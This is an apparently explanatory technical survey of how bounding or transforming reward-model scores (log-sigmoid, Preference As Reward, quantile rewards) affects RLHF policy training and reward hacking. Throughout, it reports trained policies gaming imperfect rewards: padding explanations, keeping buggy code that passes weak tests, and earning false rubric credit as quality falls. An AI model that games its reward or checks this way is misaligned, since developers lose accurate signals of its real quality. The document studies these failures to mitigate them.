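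Language models that act as judges often use only part of the scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 15 Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps and gave each one either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written comments were coherent, so the problem lay in its use of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that language models using a clinical scale from 0 to 5 gave marks that were too high for the worst cases and too low for the best. Models trained on graded examples mostly avoided this.

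A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o graded on a 99-point scale and gave a multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036, 18 times that of the number next to it. Liu and colleagues found that the best range depended on the judge and the dataset.

Policy training suffers most when scores crowd near the top of the scale, because a good policy produces mostly good responses. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), language models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 judges gave scores concentrated near 10, which made the solutions hard to tell apart, while two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale.

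The expected grade can separate some responses that share a top grade, but the cap limits the gap between them. Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of a 5 and another has a 99 per cent chance, with the remaining probability on 4. Their scores are 4.90 and 4.99, and the second could never lead the first by more than 0.10, however good it was. Such a small gap can still matter if the KL coefficient is small. At β = 0.05, a lead of 0.09 makes the ideal policy's odds of producing the second response rather than the first about 6 times the reference policy's odds. An error of 0.09 in the expected grade would have the same effect.

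## Transforming a finished score before policy training

A developer who bounds the scores of a finished reward model has to decide how much to reward the policy for each improvement. One way is to define what counts as a good response and derive the score from that definition.

### Deriving the log-sigmoid score

Wang and colleagues, who proposed centring scores on a reference response, call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that response y is good is

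P(good | x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

They then set a goal for training: the policy should write what the starting model would write if it produced only good responses. By Bayes' rule, each response's probability should be proportional to

π₀(y|x) × P(good | x, y)

Raising P(good | x, y) to the power 1/β makes the goal stricter. At β = 0.05, for example, the result is the probability that 20 independent judges would all prefer the response to the reference.

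Policy training with a KL penalty has the ideal solution π₀(y|x) exp(u(x, y)/β), up to a constant, where u is the score that the policy receives. This matches the goal if exp(u/β) equals P(good | x, y)^(1/β). Taking logarithms gives

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

If the judgments are independent, adding the log-transformed scores for several qualities gives the log-probability that a response is good on all of them.

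In the earlier example, two responses beat the reference 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time. With β = 1, raw scores favour the stronger response by a factor of about 10, while transformed scores favour it by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that if the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses.

The log-sigmoid score can't rise above 0, but it has no lower limit. Far below the reference, it almost equals the centred score, r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref), so a centred score of −30 stays at −30. If two responses beat the reference 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent of the time, the better one gains a factor of 10 with either raw or transformed scores. Training therefore still strongly discourages bad responses but gives little reward for improving good ones.

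Wang and colleagues tested the transformation with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, they estimated the 85th-percentile reference with two models that predict the mean and standard deviation of the starting model's scores on each prompt. At equal KL divergence, policies trained on transformed scores had higher win rates than those trained on raw scores, under both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller one, so it may share some of the smaller one's errors, but PaLM 2 provides a more independent check.

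Policies trained on the transformed scores also produced fewer responses with very high or very low raw scores. They less often formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional such as a doctor or lawyer, both of which the reward models scored too highly. Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Centring alone made no difference, as expected with a KL penalty, and the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than raw scores.

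### Preference As Reward

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* drops the logarithm and gives the policy the predicted preference itself. The method, called Preference As Reward, samples M reference responses from the starting model and averages over them:

s(x, y) = (1/M) × sum over m of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_m))

Its design follows two rules. The policy's score should be bounded, because very large rewards make the critic's task harder. It should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because high scores are easier to exploit than low ones. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, so its centred scores begin near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest.

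The table compares the two transformations for a single reference response.

| Centred score | log σ | Slope | σ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

The two curves have almost the same slope well above the reference. Well below it, the log-sigmoid rises almost as fast as the original score, while Preference As Reward is nearly flat. If two responses beat the reference 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent of the time, Preference As Reward favours the better one by a factor of only 1.01 at β = 1. A policy that starts near the reference may rarely produce responses this poor, but the method does little to make them rarer.

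### The UltraFeedback experiment

The researchers compared Preference As Reward with seven other methods. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy with PPO on about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model gave the better response the higher score in about 70 per cent of test pairs.

Four of the other methods transform the score. Running standardisation subtracts the running mean of the scores and divides by their running standard deviation. Running clipping limits scores to within one standard deviation of the running mean. Min-max scaling computes (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) from the running minimum and maximum. The fourth applies the log-sigmoid to the score. The remaining three methods change the reward model: one averages the weights of five models, one adds an L2 penalty during training, and one uses a separate head to absorb the effect of response length.

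The next table gives results after one pass through the prompts. Length-adjusted win rates are measured against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations out of 10.

| Method | Adjusted win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Averaged reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 | 1,073 |
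| L2 penalty | 0.0% | 1.45 | 1,868 |
| Separate length head | 0.0% | 1.36 | 3,672 |
| Running standardisation | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Running clipping | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Five of the nine trained policies had collapsed by the end of the run. When a user asked a policy trained on unshaped scores for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it replied with a string of phrases such as "enchanting architectural mosaics". The L2 penalty may have failed because it sets no hard limit on the scores of new responses.

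The log-sigmoid policy did not collapse. Its MT-Bench score was higher than the starting model's, and its win rate without the length adjustment was 53.8 per cent. But its win rate on the test set had begun to fall while its reward model score kept rising.

### Why running limits can fail

Clipping also bounds the score at any given moment, but the policy can raise the limits by raising its scores. Suppose the scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 early in training, which puts the limits at −1 and 3. If the policy later raises the running mean to 6 and the standard deviation stays the same, the limits become 4 and 8. A raw score of 7 would then stay at 7, whereas early in training it would have been clipped to 3.

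Fixed limits worked better. When the researchers replaced each score r with min(r, c), where c is a constant ceiling, reward hacking decreased, and lower ceilings reduced it further. This supports the view that the drift caused the failure, rather than clipping itself.

The limits of min-max scaling can move as well, yet it came second, possibly because it shrinks the differences between scores. If raw scores have ranged from −5 to 10, min-max scaling divides them by 15, so one extra raw point adds about 0.07 to the score, whereas with clipping it adds 1 inside the limits. At the same KL coefficient of 0.005, the penalty is therefore 15 times as strong relative to the min-max scores. Preference As Reward also shrinks differences, since one extra raw point never adds more than 0.25. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 without any transformation also improved the win rate, so part of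 both methods' advantage may come from a relatively stronger penalty.

Differences in scale could also help explain the log-sigmoid's weaker result here. Wang and colleagues varied the KL coefficient and compared policies at equal KL divergence. The smallest coefficient they used with transformed helpfulness scores was about 0.02, four times the value in the UltraFeedback experiment. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable because the two projects used different reward models, but a fair test would still tune the coefficient for each transformation.

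### Where the curve should be steep

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* also compares several S-shaped curves, with and without centring. The centred versions consistently had higher win rates, and a single reference response worked about as well as ten. The sigmoid of the raw score did much worse because, without centring, all the responses to a prompt can land on the flat part of the curve.

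A curve can also be steepest at the wrong scores. One version used σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the centred score. Its slope is 0.0004 at z = 0, where training starts, and peaks at 0.75 at z = 3. With this version, the policy improved slowly at first and later began reward hacking.

The reward model's calibration helps explain the hacking. Its predicted preference for the policy's response over the reference initially tracked the win rate that DeepSeek-V3 measured. Above about 0.8, the relationship weakened, so a higher prediction was no longer a reliable sign of a better response. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of 1.39. Only a fifth of Preference As Reward's range lies above that score, compared with more than 99 per cent of the shifted curve's range. Almost all the reward available under the shifted curve is therefore for scores that are poor evidence of quality.

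*SHIFT* (2026), which trains video generators to produce better motion, reports that applying a sigmoid to reward scores stalled training. Its reward models are classifiers with unbounded outputs, and the researchers applied the sigmoid without centring these outputs. The results crowded near 0 or 1, so responses in the same group had almost equal scores. The researchers then went back to raw scores and clipped the advantages. Clipping limits the size of each update without flattening the difference between two high scores, but it doesn't limit how far the scores can rise over many updates.

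*Reward Shaping* also reports a longer test, in which Preference As Reward, min-max scaling and the averaged reward models each got a second pass through the prompts. Win rates fell for min-max scaling and the averaged reward models but stayed comparatively high and stable for Preference As Reward. The fall under min-max scaling is consistent with a maximum that keeps changing.

Preference As Reward's 70-point lead over unshaped training comes from comparing policies at the end of a run, after the unshaped one had collapsed. At each run's best checkpoint, the method's effect was limited. Its main benefit is giving developers more time to stop training before quality falls. The policy's score also levels off while its win rate is still high, so developers can use the plateau as a signal to stop without further evaluation.

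### Quantiles of the starting model's scores

Preference As Reward compares a response with several references and averages the predicted preferences. A simpler calculation is to count how many of the references the response beats. With enough references, the result approaches a quantile:

q(x, y) = the share of the starting model's responses to x that score no higher than y

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) and *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reward the policy with this quantile instead of the raw score. The quantile always lies between 0 and 1. Applying any strictly increasing function to the raw scores leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary constant for each prompt, the scale of the scores or the choice between a logistic and a normal link. It depends only on the reward model's ranking and the starting model.

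If no two responses tie, the starting model's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By definition, 30 per cent of its responses have a quantile below 0.3, and the same holds for every other level. The distribution is therefore known in advance for every prompt and reward model.

### What becomes exactly computable

The constant Z(x) in the ideal policy is the average of exp(score/β) over the starting model's responses. With raw scores, this average is very hard to estimate because a few rare, high-scoring responses dominate it. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. With quantiles, the average is a simple integral:

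Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

Z is now the same for every prompt, so each response has an exact target:

β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) = q(x, y) − β log Z

Matrenok and colleagues train the policy to match this target by minimising the squared error on one response at a time. Methods that learn from pairs of responses subtract one response's target from the other's, which cancels Z and avoids having to calculate it. The new method can learn from single responses, including ones written in advance.

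Balashankar and colleagues derive exact formulas for the ideal policy's win rate against the starting model and its KL divergence from that model. The win rate is how often the reward model ranks the policy's response above one from the starting model. For plain quantiles, the win rate is close to 1 − β and the KL divergence is close to log(1/β) − 1.

| β | Quantile above which a response gains probability | Largest gain in probability | Win rate | KL divergence |
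|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 10 times | 90% | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 20 times | 95% | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 100 times | 99% | 3.6 |

Quantile scores limit how much probability a response can gain because they are evenly spread as well as bounded. A sigmoid score also lies between 0 and 1, but one response in a million might score near 1 while the rest score near 0. At β = 0.05, the ideal policy would then make that response several hundred thousand times more likely, compared with at most 20 times under the quantile score.

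Calculating Z exactly requires only knowing the distribution of the scores. Matrenok and colleagues show that a developer can convert the quantiles into scores that follow a standard normal distribution, which have no upper or lower limit, and Z is then exactly exp(1/(2β²)).

Wang and colleagues' derivation also applies to quantiles if a good response is defined as one that the reward model ranks above a random response from the starting model. The probability that a response is good is then its quantile, q, so its score is log q. The ideal policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) q^(1/β), which is the distribution produced by best-of-n selection with n = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1, a single response from this policy would be as good, on average, as the best of 11 from the starting model. Like the log-sigmoid, log q has an upper limit of 0 and no lower limit.

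Known quantiles can also help without policy training. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses them to decide when to stop sampling responses. If the best response so far is at the 0.9 quantile, the next sample has a 10 per cent chance of beating it. The average improvement when it does is 0.05, so the expected improvement from one more sample is 0.005. A developer can weigh this against the added delay, using the same trade-off between quantile improvement and waiting time for every prompt and reward model.

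### Estimating a quantile

In practice, the quantile has to be estimated from a limited number of samples. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 responses to each training prompt. Their error bound implies that, with 95 per cent probability, no estimated quantile for a given prompt is off by more than 0.14. Lowering that bound to 0.01 would take about 18,000 responses per prompt. Scoring the 100 responses took about 29 per cent of total training time.

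Matrenok and colleagues often needed far fewer reference responses. With one reference, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the training response scores lower than the reference. This estimate is crude but right on average, and its errors tend to cancel over many prompts because the target is linear in q. One reference was enough for their main results on a dataset of responses from a stronger model. When the training responses came from the starting model, adding more references kept improving the policy. Crude estimates cause more trouble for the logarithm of the quantile, since an estimate of 0 would give a score of minus infinity.

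Ties cause another difficulty. Suppose the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the starting model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time. Under the definition above, an incorrect answer has a quantile of 0.9 and a correct one has a quantile of 1. The gap equals the success rate, so the incentive to answer correctly is weakest on the hardest problems. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, which changes the quantiles to 0.45 and 0.95 and makes the gap 0.5 whatever the success rate. The quantiles are not evenly spread in either version, so the formula for Z no longer holds, and Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate one for scores with few possible values.

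Converting scores to quantiles also discards information when the original scores are meaningful in themselves. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats a low average score under the starting model as a sign that a prompt is difficult. This makes sense for scores on a common scale, such as the share of software tests that a program passes. Quantiles remove this sign of difficulty because the starting model's average quantile is 0.5 on every prompt.

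As the policy improves, more of its responses outscore everything in the reference sample. These responses all receive a quantile of 1, so the score no longer distinguishes between them. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in rounds and replacing the starting model with the latest policy after each round. *GOPO* (2026) avoids a fixed reference by ranking each response within a group written by the current policy, which distinguishes between responses at any level of quality. But both methods raise the standard as the policy improves, as running clipping does, so training keeps rewarding higher raw scores.

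### Evidence for quantile scores

Matrenok and colleagues compared their method with three that learn from pairs of responses, training 225 models with each. On AlpacaEval 2.0, their 8-billion-parameter Llama policies had adjusted win rates of 50.6 and 49.8 per cent on two datasets, compared with 49.2 and 47.0 for the best of the other methods. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, their method led by 0.4 points on one dataset and tied on the other. On LeetCode programming problems, its average pass rate was 32.7 per cent, compared with 30.2 for the best alternative. These experiments change the training algorithm along with the score, so they don't isolate the effect of using quantiles.

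The PPO experiments in *InfAlign* come closer, because they include policies trained on the raw scores of the same reward model. At a given KL divergence, quantile scores gave higher win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness. On summarisation, they were about level with the strongest existing methods. The judge, a larger reward model trained on the same datasets, agreed with human preferences about 77 per cent of the time.

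In another experiment, *InfAlign* adds a fixed phrase to the preferred responses in the training data, then tests the reward models on pairs in which the rejected response contains the phrase. The models with calibrated scores are more accurate. An exact quantile transformation can't explain this gain, because it can't reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt. The gain must come from something else, such as a difference in how the calibrated scores were trained or estimated.

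### Matching the curve to how people will use the policy

Once the quantiles are known, a developer can apply a further function to them. Balashankar and colleagues chose this function according to how the policy would be used. If users will sample four responses and keep the best, the policy should sometimes produce an excellent response, even if it also produces some poor ones. But even the worst response has to be acceptable if an attacker will sample four and keep the most harmful.

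The formulas make it possible to compare candidate functions without training a model for each. Plain quantiles are the best choice when users take a single response, because the average quantile equals the win rate against the starting model. For best-of-4 selection, exp(10q) was close to the best possible function. It is about 150 times as steep at q = 1 as at q = 0.5, so most of the reward goes to the very best responses. For worst-of-4 selection, −exp(−10q) was nearly optimal. It rises quickly for poor responses and then levels off.

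In training, the exponential functions improved best-of-4 win rates over the strongest existing methods by up to 3 per cent on helpfulness and 8 per cent on summarisation. On harmlessness, they improved the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5 per cent. The advantage of exp(10q) conflicts with the rule that a score should level off as it rises. That rule guards against errors in the reward model. The formulas behind exp(10q) treat the reward model's ranking as correct, so they do not account for such errors.

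The choice of function matters less when β is very small. Matrenok and colleagues prove that a large class of increasing functions then give nearly the same ideal policy, provided that β is scaled by each function's slope at q = 1. This is because the policy puts almost all of its probability on responses near the top quantile, where any smooth curve is close to a straight line. For instance, q² has a slope of 2 at q = 1, so using it with twice the β gives nearly the same policy as using plain quantiles.

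## What a bound prevents in reward hacking, and what it does not

A bound on the score limits how far training can push the policy towards any one response, so it can help when the reward model's errors are in the size of its scores. It can't correct a reward model that ranks a bad response above a good one.

### How far a bounded score can move the policy

Suppose that all the scores for a prompt lie in an interval of width B. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(r/β)/Z(x). Since Z(x) is an average of exp(r/β), it can't be smaller than exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the bottom of the interval. The multiplier is therefore at most

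exp(r_max/β) / exp(r_min/β) = exp(B/β)

By the same reasoning, no response's probability falls by more than this factor. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this two-sided limit to rule out candidate policies before learning begins.

The KL divergence has a limit too. Imagine strengthening the optimisation gradually, by raising s from 0 to 1/β in a policy proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(s × r(x, y)). The KL divergence from the starting model grows at a rate of s times the variance of the scores under the current policy. Scores in an interval of width B have a variance of at most B²/4, so the total is at most

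(B²/4) × (1/β)²/2 = B²/(8β²)

The first limit also implies that the KL divergence is at most B/β, which is the tighter of the two bounds when B/β is above 8.

Both limits depend only on the ratio B/β, so a range of 10 with β = 1 gives the same protection as a range of 1 with β = 0.1. The last column of the table gives the worst case for an exploit that the starting model produces once in a million responses. In the worst case, the exploit gets the highest possible score and every other response gets the lowest.

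| B/β | Largest multiplier | Largest KL divergence | Largest final share of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.13 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 148 | 3.1 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁸ | 20 | 99.8% |

The last row applies to a sigmoid score with β = 0.05, where the share of responses that use an exploit can rise from one in a million to nearly all.

The guarantee also requires B to be the range of the total reward for a response. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example in which a policy chooses repeatedly between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. At β = 1, each choice of the better action multiplies the sequence's probability by 1.46, so a sequence of 20 such choices becomes about 2,000 times as likely, although no single reward exceeds 1.

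The guarantee also assumes that training preserves the scale of the scores, which GRPO's standardisation does not. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), which predicts the result of policy training by combining policies already trained on other rewards, notes that its GRPO recipe discards the scale of the reward, so a policy moves about the same distance from the starting model whatever reward it trains on. Shrinking B therefore has no effect on this kind of training.

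### A good response and an exploit

In this example, a good response has a centred score of 6 and an exploit has a centred score of 12. The table shows the factor by which the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of the exploit relative to another response.

| β | Against the good response, raw scores | Against the good response, sigmoid scores | Against an ordinary response (centred score 0), sigmoid scores |
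|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.002 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 10⁵² | 1.05 | 22,000 |
| 0.005 | 10⁵²¹ | 1.6 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The sigmoid nearly removes the exploit's advantage over the good response, because their bounded scores are 0.99999 and 0.9975. If the starting model rarely produces the exploit and often produces the good response, the trained policy will do the same. However, the exploit still scores slightly higher, so training favours it at every β, and more strongly as β shrinks.

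This protection comes from the sigmoid's flat top, not the width of its range. Dividing the raw scores by 12 would also put all three responses between 0 and 1, but the exploit would still score 0.5 higher than the good response, which at β = 0.05 favours the exploit by a factor of 22,000.

As the last column shows, the sigmoid gives the exploit as much reward as a good response, and far more than an ordinary one. On a hard prompt, where the starting model almost never writes a good response, the exploit may be the only way to get a reward near the maximum. Training will then strongly favour the exploit, whether or not the score is bounded.

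Group standardisation can remove the protection that a bound gives. If half the responses in a GRPO group are good and half are exploits, their standardised scores are −1 and 1 whether the reward is raw or passed through a sigmoid. The sigmoid's flat top helps only when the group also contains worse responses. In a group of six ordinary responses, one good response and one exploit, the good response and the exploit get advantages of 0.90 and 2.33 with raw scores, but 1.73 and 1.74 with sigmoid scores. As the policy improves and ordinary responses disappear from the groups, the small gap between the sigmoid scores of good responses and exploits produces a larger difference in advantage.

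### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

The strongest theoretical argument for a bound concerns rare but very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the response's true quality and X is the reward model's error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

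They prove that if scores under the starting model are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The policy copies the starting model almost all the time and otherwise produces an extremely high-scoring response. To gain at least c in average score, it needs to exceed a threshold t with probability c/t. The next table gives the KL divergence needed for a gain of about 5 when the starting model exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and with probability exp(−t) (light-tailed).

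| Threshold t | Share of responses above t after training | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.001 | 5.0 |

With the heavy tail, higher thresholds let the policy achieve the same gain with less divergence from the starting model, because it needs the extreme responses less often. In the last row, 99.995 per cent of responses still come from the starting model's usual range, so average quality hardly changes if quality is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Changing β doesn't help, because the average of exp(U/β) is infinite for every β, so the formula for the ideal policy has no finite Z(x).

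Bounding the scores prevents a policy from gaining a large average score while staying very close to the reference policy. If scores lie in an interval of width B, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain to B√(KL/2), where KL is the policy's divergence from the reference. With scores between 0 and 1, a policy at a KL divergence of 0.001 can gain at most about 0.02. Light-tailed scores also prevent large gains at small divergences, because the possible gain shrinks to zero along with the KL divergence. A linear head therefore doesn't need a bound for this purpose if its errors are already light-tailed.

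Kwa and colleagues measured the score distributions of two public reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were approximately normal, which is light-tailed. Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat were also approximately normal, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that using it for 1 per cent of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find an exploit that requires less divergence, but on this evidence, the enormous errors that a bound prevents are uncommon in ordinary reward models.

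Kwa and colleagues' positive result for light-tailed scores needs a further assumption. If the error X is independent of the quality V, and V has no upper limit, then average quality rises without limit as β falls to zero. They think that real reward models violate the independence assumption, and they show that it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and scores are exact except for responses with a quality between −1 and 1, which have zero-mean random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the very highest scores then belong to middling responses with large positive errors. A sigmoid wouldn't change which responses score highest, so selecting the top scorers would fail in the same way.

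### Where to apply the bound, and when it does harm

The bound has to apply to each response's score before the scores are averaged. Kwa and colleagues warn against an objective that applies a bounded function to the average score, σ(E[U]), and then subtracts the KL penalty. Suppose σ is the sigmoid, one response in 10,000 scores 1,000,000, and the rest score 0. The average score is 100, and σ(100) is almost exactly 1, so one rare exploit is enough to bring the bounded term almost to its maximum. If the sigmoid applies to each score first, the average is 0.50005, barely above the 0.5 it would be without the exploit.

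In the first version, once the average reward is high enough, the objective can improve only by reducing the KL divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, the best policies therefore stay very close to the starting model, add a few extreme exploits and gain almost no quality.

A bound can also introduce error when large differences in reward are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. The concern seems weaker for many language tasks, since a response that is far better than the reference has less room to improve. It does apply to rare harms, where a lower limit on the score could give a dangerous response the same penalty as a useless one.

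### Falling quality without extreme scores

Reward hacking was common in experiments well before anyone measured the tails of reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied it using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on its labels. The paper then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

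The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

d(a − b d) for best-of-n selection

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. The formula for best-of-n selection, fitted on samples of up to 1,000 responses, also predicted the results for 60,000. Since best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, this decline would have been identical with a sigmoid on the reward model.

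Simple random error can't explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, so quality keeps rising with the score. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in Gao's experiments depended on quality, because responses with high error also had features that made them worse. That would produce reward hacking even with light-tailed scores, and a bound aimed at heavy tails wouldn't address it.

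Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that it acted like early stopping: a stronger penalty stopped the policy at a smaller KL divergence but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. A bound that works only by lowering B/β should have the same effect, since lowering B/β is equivalent to raising β. A bound that also flattens the top of the curve can do more, because it changes which responses gain probability. This may explain why the log-sigmoid score gave better policies than raw scores at equal KL divergence in experiments by Wang and colleagues, although Preference As Reward did little to improve the best checkpoint.

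### Bounded rewards that policies still exploit

Code training often uses a bounded reward of 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If the tests are weak, some wrong programs pass every time and earn the full reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train two sets of policies on the same 250 short Python problems. One set earned rewards from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other from a separate collection of about 105 per problem.

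Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set of tests, and 48 per cent contained real bugs. The training used no KL penalty, so B/β was infinite and the range of the reward did not limit how far the policy could move.

The damage was nevertheless small. After 400 steps, the policies trained on the larger test collection scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Training seems to have preserved these mistakes without teaching the policies to seek out weak tests. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, and Zhang draws no conclusion about larger models.

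Repairing the tests is also difficult. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 62 per cent of the repair tests that language models wrote rejected the correct solution.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found clearer harm in a setting where they could calculate the true reward exactly. Their policies explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by citing features of the request. The true reward was high if an explanation cited the features that mattered and no others. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on various imperfect substitutes for this reward, most of which had a maximum of 1.

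One substitute reward measured only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing extra features could never lower this score, so the policies padded their explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. The substitute score reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Policies trained on the true reward averaged 0.871. In ten further runs with other models and settings, training on this substitute always did worse than training on the true reward, by more than two standard errors in seven runs.

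A second substitute rewarded any explanation that gave the right decision. Almost every response soon scored 1, and 137 of the 150 training steps had no score differences to learn from.

Before training, the researchers estimated how often each substitute would score the worse of two explanations higher. This was 21 per cent for the sufficiency check and 50 per cent, no better than guessing, for the decision check. Substitutes that gave inaccurate scores but mostly kept the right order did no measurable harm. A sigmoid can't reduce how often a substitute ranks the worse explanation higher.

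Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response, are another common source of bounded rewards. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response satisfies, from 0 to 1. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions and compared the checker's verdicts with those of three stronger models. They counted how often all three stronger models rejected a criterion that the checker had marked as newly satisfied since the previous checkpoint.

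| Checker | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

With the weaker checker, a growing share of the apparent progress was false. A typical error was giving full credit when a criterion asked for two things and the response contained only one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with this checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger checker was still improving at the end.

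Even when training used a better checker, GPT-OSS-120B, judges who compared whole responses without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one. The trained policies covered more of the rubric's points but became less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubric's omissions caused this part of the problem, and neither a more accurate checker nor a narrower range of scores would supply the missing criteria.

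### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Policy training gives the most weight to the responses that score highest, so errors there matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive how much. They measure true quality in quantiles and assume that the reward model's scores are spread in the same way. The reward model can therefore only be wrong about the order. Write g(u) for the true quality of a response that scores u. The ideal policy's average quality, which is also its win rate against the starting model, is

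∫₀¹ g(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

Because of the factor exp(u/β), errors at high scores have exponentially more influence than errors at low scores. The formula gives the following win rates for a reward model that ranks responses correctly, one that reverses the order within the better half of responses, and one that reverses it within the worse half.

| β | KL divergence | Correct order | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
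|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 63% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 95% | 55% | 95% |

As optimisation gets stronger, errors in scoring the worse half of responses soon stop mattering, but errors in the better half make the win rate rise and then fall, which is the pattern of reward hacking. This happens even though the scores in this example are quantiles, strictly bounded between 0 and 1.

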